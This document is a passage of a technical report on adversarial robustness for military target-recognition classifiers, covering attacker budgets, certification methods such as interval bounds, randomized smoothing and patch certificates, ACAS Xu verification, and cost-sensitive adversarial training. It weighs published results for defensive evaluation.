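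The probability used must be the chance of achieving the attacker's aim, rather than of fooling the model in a single video frame. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a patch that worked in 99 per cent of frames would fail about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, assuming that errors in successive frames are independent. Successive frames are similar, so a good patch might work for considerably longer, but a high success rate per frame still overstates the chance of crossing a valley unseen.

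Kireev and colleagues suggest also subtracting the attacker's expected loss if caught. A smuggler risks prison, while a launcher crew may attract attention with a strange pattern on the roof. If the pattern prevented ten strikes in every hundred but drew two that would not otherwise have happened, the net gain would be eight percentage points.

Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, not exact prices, because a system that withstands the attacks a given budget can buy at low prices also withstands those it can buy at higher prices. For the same reason, the defender needs an upper bound on what success is worth to the attacker. Both bounds can be badly wrong in war, where a launcher may be worth far more on the first night than its purchase price.

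Using one budget for all targets is therefore a mistake. In tests on three data sets, Kireev and colleagues found that defences which treated every input as equally important could make a model less robust against attackers who valued some inputs more. The tests used tabular records, but the reasoning also applies to images and radar. A classifier should withstand more expensive disguises on missile launchers than on lorries, and missing a launcher also does the defender the most harm.

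Since the right budget is uncertain, testers should measure performance over a range of budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that the usual robust accuracy figure applies to one fixed budget, and proposes attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error on each input. Planners can then see how accuracy falls as the budget grows. The method uses norms to measure the size of a change, but a tester could do the same with decals one, two and three metres wide.

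### What the attacker knows

Learning how a classifier works also costs an attacker money, but that knowledge can leak all at once. An army that flies a classifier over enemy territory will eventually lose a drone, and the wreck may contain the model's parameters. The enemy can also learn by watching which vehicles the drones strike and which they pass over, though this is slow and loses some vehicles. A smuggler at an airport may get only one attempt, which leaves little chance to learn from repeated observation.

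Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting a model's parameters and training data first, but their own figures only weakly support prioritising the training data. In their test on small photographs, having the training data helped an attacker no more than knowing the architecture, and an attacker with neither did almost as well.

Public models narrow the gap further. Developers often start from a model trained on public images and adjust it for their own task, as Shrestha and colleagues did for most of the models they attacked. An enemy who guesses which public model was used can download it and build a classifier similar to the real one without stealing anything.

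How much a related model helps an attacker seems to depend on the attack. Shrestha and colleagues compared two pixel-labelling models that shared part of their design. Against one model, a decal designed with full knowledge of it had a net attack rate of 0.152, while a decal designed on the related model had a rate of 0.060. They ran each design only once. Still, the drop was proportionally much larger than in RAND's digital test, so keeping a model secret may protect it better against printed patterns than against altered files.

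The safest rule is to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model but only realistic physical means. Details of the model can leak without the defender noticing, while physical limits such as the size of a roof and the range of colours a printer can produce change little. Whether the attacker also knows the location is a separate decision. The Australian team had photographed the street and the car park beforehand, which an enemy can do at its own airfield but not along every road a launcher might take.

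An attacker's full knowledge of a model can go out of date. If the defender replaces the model every month, a pattern designed on last month's parameters is used against a related model instead of the one it was designed for. Gilmer and colleagues stress that the order in which attacker and defender move matters, because a defender who has seen the attack can train on it. A requirement that covers only known patterns is therefore much easier to meet than one that covers patterns designed after the model enters service.

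### Budgets that no classifier can meet

No weapon's classifier can withstand every disturbance. Suppose an image of a launcher and an image of a lorry are no more than 2*ε* apart. The image halfway between them is then within *ε* of both, so an attacker who can change an image by up to *ε* can turn either one into it. The classifier must give that halfway image a single label, which will be wrong for at least one of the two originals. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change each by up to 0.5, every picture can be turned into the same uniform grey.

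Gilmer and colleagues argue that a useful threat model must rule out attacks that always succeed, because allowing them leaves nothing to study. A physical example is hiding a launcher inside a closed shed. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard set of tests for robust classifiers, lists excessively large perturbations among the criticisms of an earlier benchmark.

Setting the budget too high also does harm, because models trained to resist attacks often make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one such model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time, and another was never the best choice. The extra mistakes on ordinary inputs also help an enemy who alters nothing and uses inputs the model already gets wrong.

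The 7.1 per cent figure counts every error equally. If an error under attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the same model would be worth using once about one input in 1,300 was an attack. High stakes can therefore justify losing more accuracy on ordinary inputs than would be sensible in a shopping app, but there is still a limit to how much.

A workable budget for the drone that searches for launchers might look like this, with hypothetical figures:

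| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Roof pattern | One panel up to 2.5 m wide, in printable colours |
| Radar reflectors | Four per vehicle, each up to 30 cm wide |
| Decoys | 130 in the search area |
| Camera | 0.056 m per pixel or finer, within 60 degrees of vertical |
| Attacker's knowledge | All model parameters, but not the drone's route |

The enemy can still exceed these limits, for example with reflectors large enough to obscure the whole vehicle. A classifier cannot identify an object from information the sensor never recorded. But it can be required to mark such an object "unknown" instead of "lorry", so that a person or another sensor checks it.

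## What a mathematical proof of robustness covers

Testing a classifier against a budget can show only that the attacks somebody tried did not work. For some classifiers and budgets, a computer can prove that no attack within the budget works. Researchers call such a proof a certificate, and each one concerns a single input. If *f*(*x*) is the label for an image *x*, and *B*(*x*) is the set of all altered versions within the budget, a certificate is a proof that

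$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every }x'\in B(x)$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. The true accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between this figure and the robust accuracy that testers measure with real attacks, because testers may miss an attack that works and a certification method may fail to find a proof that exists.

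*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides certification methods into two groups. Exact methods always determine whether an allowed change to an image would alter its classification, but they are too slow for large networks. Conservative methods are faster, but they sometimes fail to certify an image even though no allowed change would alter its classification.

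### Pushing intervals through a network

The simplest conservative method, interval bound propagation, follows a whole range of pixel values through the network instead of a single image. Take an invented picture of a launcher with only two pixels, whose brightness levels are $x_1=12$ and $x_2=8$. The network has two neurons, one for each class:

$$\text{launcher score}=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2)\qquad \text{lorry score}=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-13)$$

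The scores are 16 and 7, so the label is "launcher", with a lead of 9.

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to one level. The launcher score is lowest, at 13, when $x_1$ is 11 and $x_2$ is 9. The lorry score is highest, at 9, when $x_1$ is 13 and $x_2$ is 9. These bounds give a certificate that the launcher leads by at least 4 under any such change.

| | Original | Changes of up to 1 level | Changes of up to 2 levels |
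|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 12 | 11 to 13 | 10 to 14 |
| Second pixel | 8 | 7 to 9 | 6 to 10 |
| Launcher score | 16 | 13 to 19 | 10 to 22 |
| Lorry score | 7 | 5 to 9 | 3 to 11 |
| Launcher's lead | 9 | 4 to 14 | −1 to 19 |

For changes of up to two levels, the method cannot rule out a lead of −1, so it does not certify the image. But no such change would alter the label, because the smallest possible lead is 3. The method's bound is too low because it combines the lowest launcher score, which requires the first pixel to be 10, with the highest lorry score, which requires the same pixel to be 14.

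Splitting the range into pieces removes much of this slack. If the first pixel lies between 10 and 12, the same calculation gives a lead of at least 1, and if it lies between 12 and 14, a lead of at least 3. The two pieces cover every allowed change, so the image is now certified.

Leading tools combine this kind of splitting with tighter bounds. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the annual contest reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Entrants earned 10 points for a correct proof or a working counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, presumably because a false proof is much worse than none. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) applies an earlier tool from the same family to networks that steer cars, and splits the range of disturbance strengths into 16 pieces. With only four pieces, one of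 the bounds was 7 per cent above the permitted steering error.

Splitting is easy when only one quantity varies, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and halving the range of each would produce 2 to the power of 150,528 pieces. Tools select their splits carefully, but the bounds still get looser from layer to layer, so large networks are hard to certify this way.

Another approach limits how fast the scores can change. If the lead can change by at most *K* for each unit of distance between two images, a lead of *m* cannot disappear within a distance of *m*/*K*. In the two-pixel example, *K* is about 2.24, so no change with an $L_2$ length below 9/2.24, or about 4.0, can alter the label. Engineers usually cannot calculate *K* exactly for a deep network, so they multiply the limits of its layers to get an upper bound. In the example, that bound is 3.26, which gives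 a safe distance of only 2.8. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces this underestimate of the safe distance by building the network from layers that rotate or shift the data without stretching it.

### Voting on noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with a network of any design or size, because it only requires running the network many times. The method adds random noise to every value in the image, classifies the result, repeats this with fresh noise, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning label cannot change if the attacker's alteration has an $L_2$ length below

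$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 99 per cent of the area under the curve lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.326$ and, by symmetry, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.326$.

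If *σ* is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.99 and $p_B$ is 0.01, then

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(2.326+2.326)\approx1.16$$

The proof relies on the overlap between noisy copies of the original image and noisy copies of the altered image. Many noisy pictures could have come from either image, so the vote cannot change abruptly. In this example, an alteration of length 1 could reduce the winner's share from 99 to 63 per cent at worst. At length 1.16, the worst case is 50 per cent, and the guarantee ends.

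A computer cannot calculate the two probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and cautious estimates, which left at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, a *σ* of 0.5 gives a radius of only about 1.9.

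Predicting the label alone is faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12 per cent of ordinary images because the vote was too close. An attacker working within the certified radius can also force abstentions by making the vote close. If a drone refers uncertain vehicle identifications to an analyst, this attack would fill the analyst's queue without producing a wrong label.

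A radius of 1.16 is very small for a photograph. If an attacker spreads a change of that length evenly over the 150,528 values, each value changes by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one of the 255 steps in brightness. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a length of about 1.73, so the proof does not cover it. A small sticker might change 1 per cent of the values by 0.5, a length of about 19.

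Adding more noise extends the certified radius but also makes the object harder to see. The clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier fell from 67 per cent to 44 per cent when *σ* rose from 0.25 to 1.

### Certificates for patches

A patch can completely change the pixels it covers, so patch certificates limit the area of the change instead of its length. PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, covers part of the image with a blank mask and classifies what remains. It repeats this with masks at enough positions that at least one completely hides a patch of a stated size, wherever the patch is.

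The model first classifies the image under each mask. If all the labels match, the method returns that label. Otherwise, it adds a second mask to each masked image whose label differs from the majority, and accepts that label only if it stays the same under every second mask.

The proof requires the model to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If it does, then on a patched image at least one first mask hides the patch, and the model then gives the correct label whichever second mask is added. No wrong label can hold under every second mask, because one of those masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.

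The guarantee holds for any patch pattern and position, even if the attacker knows the defence completely. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes, for its version of the guarantee, one solid rectangular patch of a size the defender knows. Its proof does not cover two patches on opposite sides of a vehicle, or a single patch slightly larger than the assumed size.

The size limit matters for vehicles seen from the air. A roof pattern fills a tiny share of a whole video frame, but many systems first cut out the vehicle and then classify the crop. If the crop is 8 metres square, a roof pattern 2.5 metres square, the largest in the hypothetical budget for the launcher search, fills almost 10 per cent of it, while most published certificates assume a pattern that fills 1 to 3 per cent of the image.

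The proofs soon fail as patches get larger. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the certified accuracy of two earlier methods fell to zero when the patch was 96 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. The paper offers a weaker guarantee, that the true label stays among the model's top few. For one image with an 80-pixel patch, its method could prove only that the true label stayed in the top 11 of 1,000 classes. That might help an analyst who reads a list of labels, but not a system that acts on the top one.

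Lyu and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet with a patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. With the defence, their best network had a clean accuracy of 83.9 per cent and a certified accuracy of 62.1 per cent. Without it, the same network's clean accuracy was 84.8 per cent, only 0.9 percentage points higher.

For CertMask itself, which uses one round of masks, Lyu and colleagues claim 84.5 and 75.5 per cent. But the voting rule they describe appears to have a flaw. With 40 masks, six of which hide any given patch, the rule accepts a label that appears exactly six times and otherwise takes the majority. An attacker might design a patch that leaves the correct label on a seventh masked image as well. No label would then appear exactly six times, and the wrong one could win by 33 votes to 7. PatchCleanser's 62.1 per cent is therefore the safer figure to rely on.

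Even that figure depends on training the network to recognise partly hidden objects. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 per cent of traffic-sign images with one normally trained network and 4.8 per cent with another, for a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent, and lowered accuracy on unattacked images with the defence in place by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The gain is large, though the researchers trained each version only once.

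They also attacked the networks with digital patches. After training on masked images, the better network labelled 85.7 per cent of the patched signs correctly, compared with a certified accuracy of 60.0 per cent. Some of the difference may be images that no patch could defeat but that the method could not certify. The rest may be images that a better attack would defeat, since these patches targeted the undefended network.

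### The best current results

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) has some of the best recent results for small changes to every value in a picture. The table also gives figures for PatchCleanser and from Hu and colleagues, who limit the $L_2$ length of the change. CIFAR-10 is the collection of small photographs in ten classes that RAND used.

| Data set | Allowed change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
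|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Every value by up to 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
| CIFAR-10 | Every value by up to 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ length up to 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | $L_2$ length up to 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
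| ImageNet | $L_2$ length up to 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | One patch, 2% of the picture | 83.9% | 62.1% | Lyu and colleagues (PatchCleanser) |

On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, an older method called SortNet does better, with 54.8 per cent clean accuracy and 40.4 per cent certified accuracy. SortNet belongs to the family of methods that limit how fast the scores can change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls this family the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for changes of that size.

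Smoothing still certifies more of ImageNet at larger radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 37 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 1, with 57 per cent clean accuracy, both higher than in Hu and colleagues' 2026 result. The newer method gives certainty instead of a high probability and does not need thousands of noisy copies, but it loses a lot of accuracy. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) claims 32.7 per cent at a radius of 1.5 and a clean accuracy of 72.3 per cent on ImageNet, though the two figures may come from models with different noise levels.

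Some of the strongest smoothing systems clean up the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from pictures. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that these systems still lead on ImageNet, but that its own method runs 9 to 12 times faster. A drone with a small processor may need the faster method, despite its weaker guarantee.

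Certified accuracy is also an average over all classes, so like overall accuracy it can be high even when the model fails completely on rare targets. A military buyer would need a separate figure for launchers.

Detectors are harder to certify than classifiers because they must also find the object. *DetectorGuard* (2021) measures certified recall, the share of real objects that the system provably reports whatever patch an attacker uses to hide them. The patch may lie on the object itself, like a pattern on a lorry's roof. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) found the guarantee weaker in this case, because the attacker can put the patch in the middle of the object and sometimes cover a small object entirely.

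Searches found no certified recall figures from 2025 or 2026, and no certified results on aerial or radar images from any year. Such results may exist, but most published certificates are for everyday photographs. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists stable performance under adversarial changes and jamming as a requirement for future radar systems.

### What a certificate leaves out

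A certificate proves that small changes to an image will not change its label, but the label may already be wrong. If a classifier labels a launcher under netting as a lorry, and scores that label well above any other, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will still label it a lorry after small changes. Researchers exclude such cases from certified accuracy because they know the true labels of their test images, but no true labels are available for the images a drone takes over enemy territory.

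Many patch certificates cannot be issued during an operation. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains that its certification procedure needs the true label, so researchers use it only for evaluation. The procedure also starts from a clean image, but a drone's picture may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify both kinds of picture. On a mixture of clean and patched ImageNet pictures, it certified 44.2 per cent for patches 16 pixels wide and 24.8 per cent for those 32 pixels wide. Because of the mixture, these figures cannot be compared directly with PatchCleanser's.

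*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) studies a weaker guarantee, that the system will warn if a patch has changed the label. This could suit a drone that can refer a vehicle to an analyst, provided clean images do not trigger so many warnings that the analyst cannot keep up.

Certified accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, does not carry over to unfamiliar scenes. If a network trained on pictures of deserts is used over a snow-covered town, the computer can still calculate a certificate for each image, but the certificate proves only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

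The proofs also start from the pixel values a camera records, so they do not establish what those values will be when somebody paints a roof or rain falls on the lens. Engineers can include such effects only by first describing them mathematically, as *Testing Between the Test Cases* does with disturbances of varying strength. If the description of rain is wrong, the proof is still mathematically valid but does not apply to real rain. The same paper treats a proof as only one part of the evidence for safety.

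Finally, the network in the proof may differ from the one in the weapon. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that most verification tools analyse an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while real chips round their results. In a common number format, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, but a more precise format gives 1. The result can also depend on the order of the additions, which may vary between machines or even between runs.

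Szász and colleagues built networks that detect differences in rounding and change their behaviour on particular hardware. Every verification tool they tested certified the ideal network and missed the hidden behaviour. This attack requires an enemy to tamper with the model before deployment, so it is a supply-chain risk rather than a danger from painted patterns. Ordinary rounding differences have much smaller effects, but a cautious developer would still base the proof on the arithmetic that the weapon's processor uses.

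### Small networks and aircraft collisions

These limits matter most for networks that take images as input. Supporters of formal proof can reply that many safety-critical networks are small and have only a few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning. Their standard example is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

The original design stored its advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), engineers proposed replacing the tables with 45 networks that take up about 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The output is one of five instructions, including a strong left turn and no turn.

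*Reluplex* (2017) tested an exact verification tool on these networks. One property from that line of work requires the system to command a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This is far more useful than a certificate for one photograph because it specifies the correct answer across a whole range of distances and speeds. Nobody can write a comparable rule that defines, in terms of pixels, when a picture shows a launcher.

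*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proved 177 regions of the input space safe for an ACAS Xu network. In 125 of them, the network could not give any wrong instruction. In the other 52, the proof ruled out only specific wrong instructions, which may be enough if those are the dangerous ones.

Even if each instruction is correct, the aircraft may still collide. As *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains, a safety proof must also account for how the aircraft move over time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favoured the system.

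They searched backwards from every position in which the two aircraft pass within 500 feet (about 150 metres) for a route from a safe starting point. To make the number of cases finite, they rounded the inputs to a grid before each run of the network. The search usually found a collision course within a minute, and the original network, without rounding, also failed on it. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

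The researchers did prove a narrower result, that the version with rounded inputs always avoids the intruder if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 305 to 366 metres per second). The computer checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The networks are supposed to work from 100 feet per second upwards, so the proof covers less than a fifth of their speed range.

Results for related networks are similarly mixed. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that earlier researchers proved a vertical collision avoidance network correct in some special cases and incorrect in others.

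The failed proof was still worth attempting because it found collisions that random simulation could easily miss. Bak and Tran ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft flew at different heights that were converging, batches averaged 0.07 collisions each, so most would have found none. The backward search found such collisions quickly, including some at speeds where 150 million simulations had found none.

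An air-defence classifier that uses a track's speed, height, climb rate and transponder reply could be small enough to analyse completely. Engineers might prove that it never labels a track "hostile" if the track is slow, climbing and transmitting a civil code. That would not have protected the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot battery received no reply from the aircraft's transponder. An enemy aircraft could also avoid the "hostile" label by flying slowly, climbing and transmitting a civil code, so commanders would have to decide whether they want this property before engineers prove it.

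## Training a classifier to resist the costliest errors first

A proof shows how robust a finished network is, but to make it more robust, developers have to change how they train it. The usual method is adversarial training, which alters each training image to increase the error as much as a stated limit on the alteration allows, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered images.

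*ARMOR*, a 2026 paper on radar target recognition (and a different work from the aerial patch study of the same name), gives the formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *θ* stands for the parameters, *L* for the error and *B*(*x*) for all versions of image *x* within the budget. The inner maximum represents the attack and the outer minimum the training. A computer cannot solve the inner problem exactly, so it runs an attack of several small steps on every image. It has to repeat the attack throughout training, because an alteration that fooled the network earlier may no longer do so. The method does not prove that the finished network will resist every alteration within the budget.

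### The price in computing and accuracy

Each attack step takes roughly as much computing as an ordinary training update, so training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) reports training times for networks that recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. One pass through the data took 20.7 seconds with ordinary training and 328.5 seconds with adversarial training, about 16 times as long. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that the extra computing has limited adversarial training on large data sets. Its ImageNet tests used three attack steps instead of ten.

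Robust networks can also take more computation to run. According to *ARMOR*, they often need to be wider or deeper, which is a problem on a small satellite or a drone. *ARMOR* removed the less useful parts of its trained networks, making them up to 18.3 times smaller while keeping the loss of robustness within a set tolerance. Much of the extra computation may therefore be avoidable.

The loss of accuracy on clean images is harder to avoid. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 per value, the robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same design. With a budget of 8/255, the gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The most robust ImageNet network classified 78.8 per cent of clean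 images correctly and 62.1 per cent under attack, while the best ordinary network reached 91.0 per cent on clean images. The newest robust network compared dates from 2024, so the gap may since have narrowed.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. One is that networks use faint patterns that help to classify ordinary images but are easy for an attacker to reverse. If tanks in the training pictures have a slightly grainier texture than lorries, an ordinary network will use the texture. Adversarial training makes the network ignore it, which discards some real information. The other explanation is that, mathematically, no classifier can maximise both accuracy and robustness for some kinds of data.

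In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) tested adversarial training on simulated radar images of cylinders, cones and two other shapes. They altered the received signal before the software turned it into an image, which is closer to what an enemy could do than editing pixels. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 89.6 to 87.1 per cent. The smallest change that fooled the network grew by about 6 per cent on average, hardly more than the measurement uncertainty. The training used a one-step attack, and a stronger one might have made the network more robust.

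### Systems that are used daily and seldom attacked

Bunzel compares the lost accuracy to an insurance premium, and suggests that a loss of 2 points may be acceptable while a loss of 10 may make a model unusable. A military force would have the less accurate classifier every day, including the many days when nobody attacks it.

Suppose drones classify 10,000 vehicles a day, and on one day a year the enemy disguises ten launchers. At the average ImageNet gap, adversarial training adds about 850 errors a day, or 310,000 a year. At 46.7 per cent, the average robust accuracy in Bunzel's ImageNet comparison, the adversarially trained network would recognise about five of the ten launchers. If an ordinary network recognised none, the force would make more than 60,000 extra errors for each launcher it found. A classifier for a few kinds of vehicle would have a different gap, but any daily loss of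 accuracy would still accumulate over the year.

Accepting 60,000 extra errors to classify one more launcher correctly may be reasonable if nearly all of them confuse one kind of lorry with another, but probably is not if even a few hundred are civilian vehicles labelled hostile.

Developers can reduce the accuracy lost to robustness in several ways. A force could use an ordinary network in quiet periods and switch to a robust one when it expects an attack, but this fails if the attack is a surprise. Another approach combines the two kinds of network. In Bunzel's comparison on CIFAR-10, a combined system came closest to the best ordinary network, with a gap of 4.3 points.

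Better training methods can also improve robustness. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two networks that identify where a photograph was taken. Standard adversarial training made neither network robust without lowering its accuracy by more than 5 points. With a method designed for the task, the networks identified the right place for 47.3 and 55.3 per cent of attacked photographs and lost 4.6 and 4.7 points of accuracy. Standard adversarial training eventually achieved more robustness, but with about three times the loss of accuracy.

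### A cost matrix inside the training

Uniform adversarial training treats all errors alike, so it protects against a lorry being labelled a bus as much as against a launcher being labelled a lorry. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) proposed giving more protection against the costlier errors. (This Zhang is not the lead author of the RAND study.) They added a cost matrix to a training method that calculates a guaranteed lead, which is the minimum margin by which the true class will outscore another class after any change within the budget.

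Let $C_{jk}$ be the cost of labelling an object of class *j* as class *k*, and let $m_{jk}(x)$ be the guaranteed lead of *j* over *k* for image *x*. The penalty for that image is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{k} C_{jk}\,e^{-m_{jk}(x)}\Big)$$

Training minimises the ordinary error on clean images plus a constant times the average penalty for each class. A larger constant makes the classifier more robust but less accurate on clean images.

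Suppose the cost is 20 for labelling a hostile vehicle civilian and 1 for the opposite error. The penalties are then:

| Guaranteed lead | Civilian labelled hostile (cost 1) | Hostile labelled civilian (cost 20) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Raising an error's cost from 1 to 20 has the same effect as requiring a lead about 3 units larger (the natural logarithm of 20). An error with zero cost adds nothing to the penalty, so training does nothing to prevent it under attack.

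The cost matrix used in training should reflect which errors an enemy can cause and would want. Those are mostly misses, so the matrix gives them more weight than wrongful shots, even though a wrongful shot is often worse. Zhang and Evans similarly note that labelling a harmless program malicious is harmful in ordinary use, but an attacker may gain only when a malicious program is labelled harmless. A force can still use its ordinary cost matrix to set the decision threshold.

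### The test on handwritten digits

Zhang and Evans tested the method on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, allowing an attacker to change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose the costs loosely with a cheque forger in mind. Reading a digit as a larger one cost the square of the difference, so reading a 1 as a 9 cost 64 and reading it as a 2 cost 1. In their comparison of four training methods, reading a digit as a smaller one always cost 0.1.

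Robust cost was the total cost of the wrong labels that the method could not rule out for each image, averaged over the images.

| Training | Errors on clean images | Average cost on clean images | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.2 |
| Ordinary with cost matrix | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.2 |
| Robust, all errors equal | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.98 |
| Robust with cost matrix | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.92 |

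Ordinary cost-sensitive training cut the average cost on clean images by 70 per cent but gave no measurable protection against attack. The cost matrix affected only how the network scored unaltered digits. Nothing in the training limited how quickly those scores could change when an attacker altered the pixels.

The score of 85.2 is the highest possible with this matrix and these test images, so the method could not rule out any wrong label for any image. But the method gives loose bounds for networks trained without it, so a real attack might not succeed every time. The fairer comparison is therefore between the two robust networks, where the cost matrix reduced the robust cost by 54 per cent.

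The results on clean images are encouraging for a system that is seldom attacked. The robust network trained with the cost matrix made almost four times as many errors as the ordinary network, but its average cost was nearly the same (0.060 against 0.054), so most of the extra errors must have been low-cost ones. Robust training that treated all errors equally raised the average cost on clean images almost fivefold.

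Protection was strongest when the cost matrix marked few errors as costly, so a commander who marks every error as critical will gain little over uniform training. The share of 4s without a guarantee fell from 10.1 to 1.0 per cent when the only costly error was reading a 4 as a 9. For even digits, the share fell only from 13.1 to 9.4 per cent when every misreading of an even digit was costly.

Zhang and Evans also used CIFAR-10, whose classes include cars, trucks, ships and aircraft. They made labelling a vehicle as an animal ten times as costly as confusing two vehicles. For changes of at most 2/255 to each pixel value, the robust cost fell from 4.18 to 3.10. They call both data sets toys and say the method needs considerable progress before use in realistic settings.

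### Certificates for the errors that matter

Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, made the idea practical for larger networks. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed one term in the standard formula for the certified radius, so that it compares the winning label with the most common label that would be a costly mistake, rather than with the runner-up.

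Suppose the noisy copies of a launcher's image get the label "launcher" 70 per cent of the time, "radar vehicle" 25 per cent and "lorry" 5 per cent, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The standard radius is

$$\frac{0.5}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.70)-\Phi^{-1}(0.25)\big)\approx0.30$$

If "lorry" is the only serious mistake, 0.05 replaces 0.25 and the radius rises to about 0.54. A change of length 0.5 could make the system call the launcher a radar vehicle, but not a lorry. The network is the same, but the guarantee now covers only the lorry error.

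Xin and colleagues also trained networks to enlarge this radius. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, they weighted missing a malignant lesion ten times as heavily as mistaking a benign one for malignant. Their method certified 34.4 per cent of malignant lesions at a radius of 0.5, compared with 21.1 per cent for the best method that treated all errors equally. Overall accuracy was about 83 per cent for both. However, their network found only 41.3 per cent of the malignant lesions even without an attack, a rate that would also be poor for a launcher detector.

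On CIFAR-10, with one costly pair of classes, the newer method and Zhang and Evans's gave similar protection (93.5 and 92.4 per cent), but the newer method had higher overall accuracy (80.9 per cent, compared with 61.2 per cent).

### Attacks aimed at the cost

An attacker can also use a cost matrix to target the costliest errors. The expected-cost rule that Hartnett and colleagues tested in 2019 limited the harm from an attack designed to raise costs, but the attack still raised the average cost by 47 per cent on the network it was designed for and by about 37 per cent on each of two others. The attack took ten steps, and the researchers found that attacks were often much more effective with 100 or 200.

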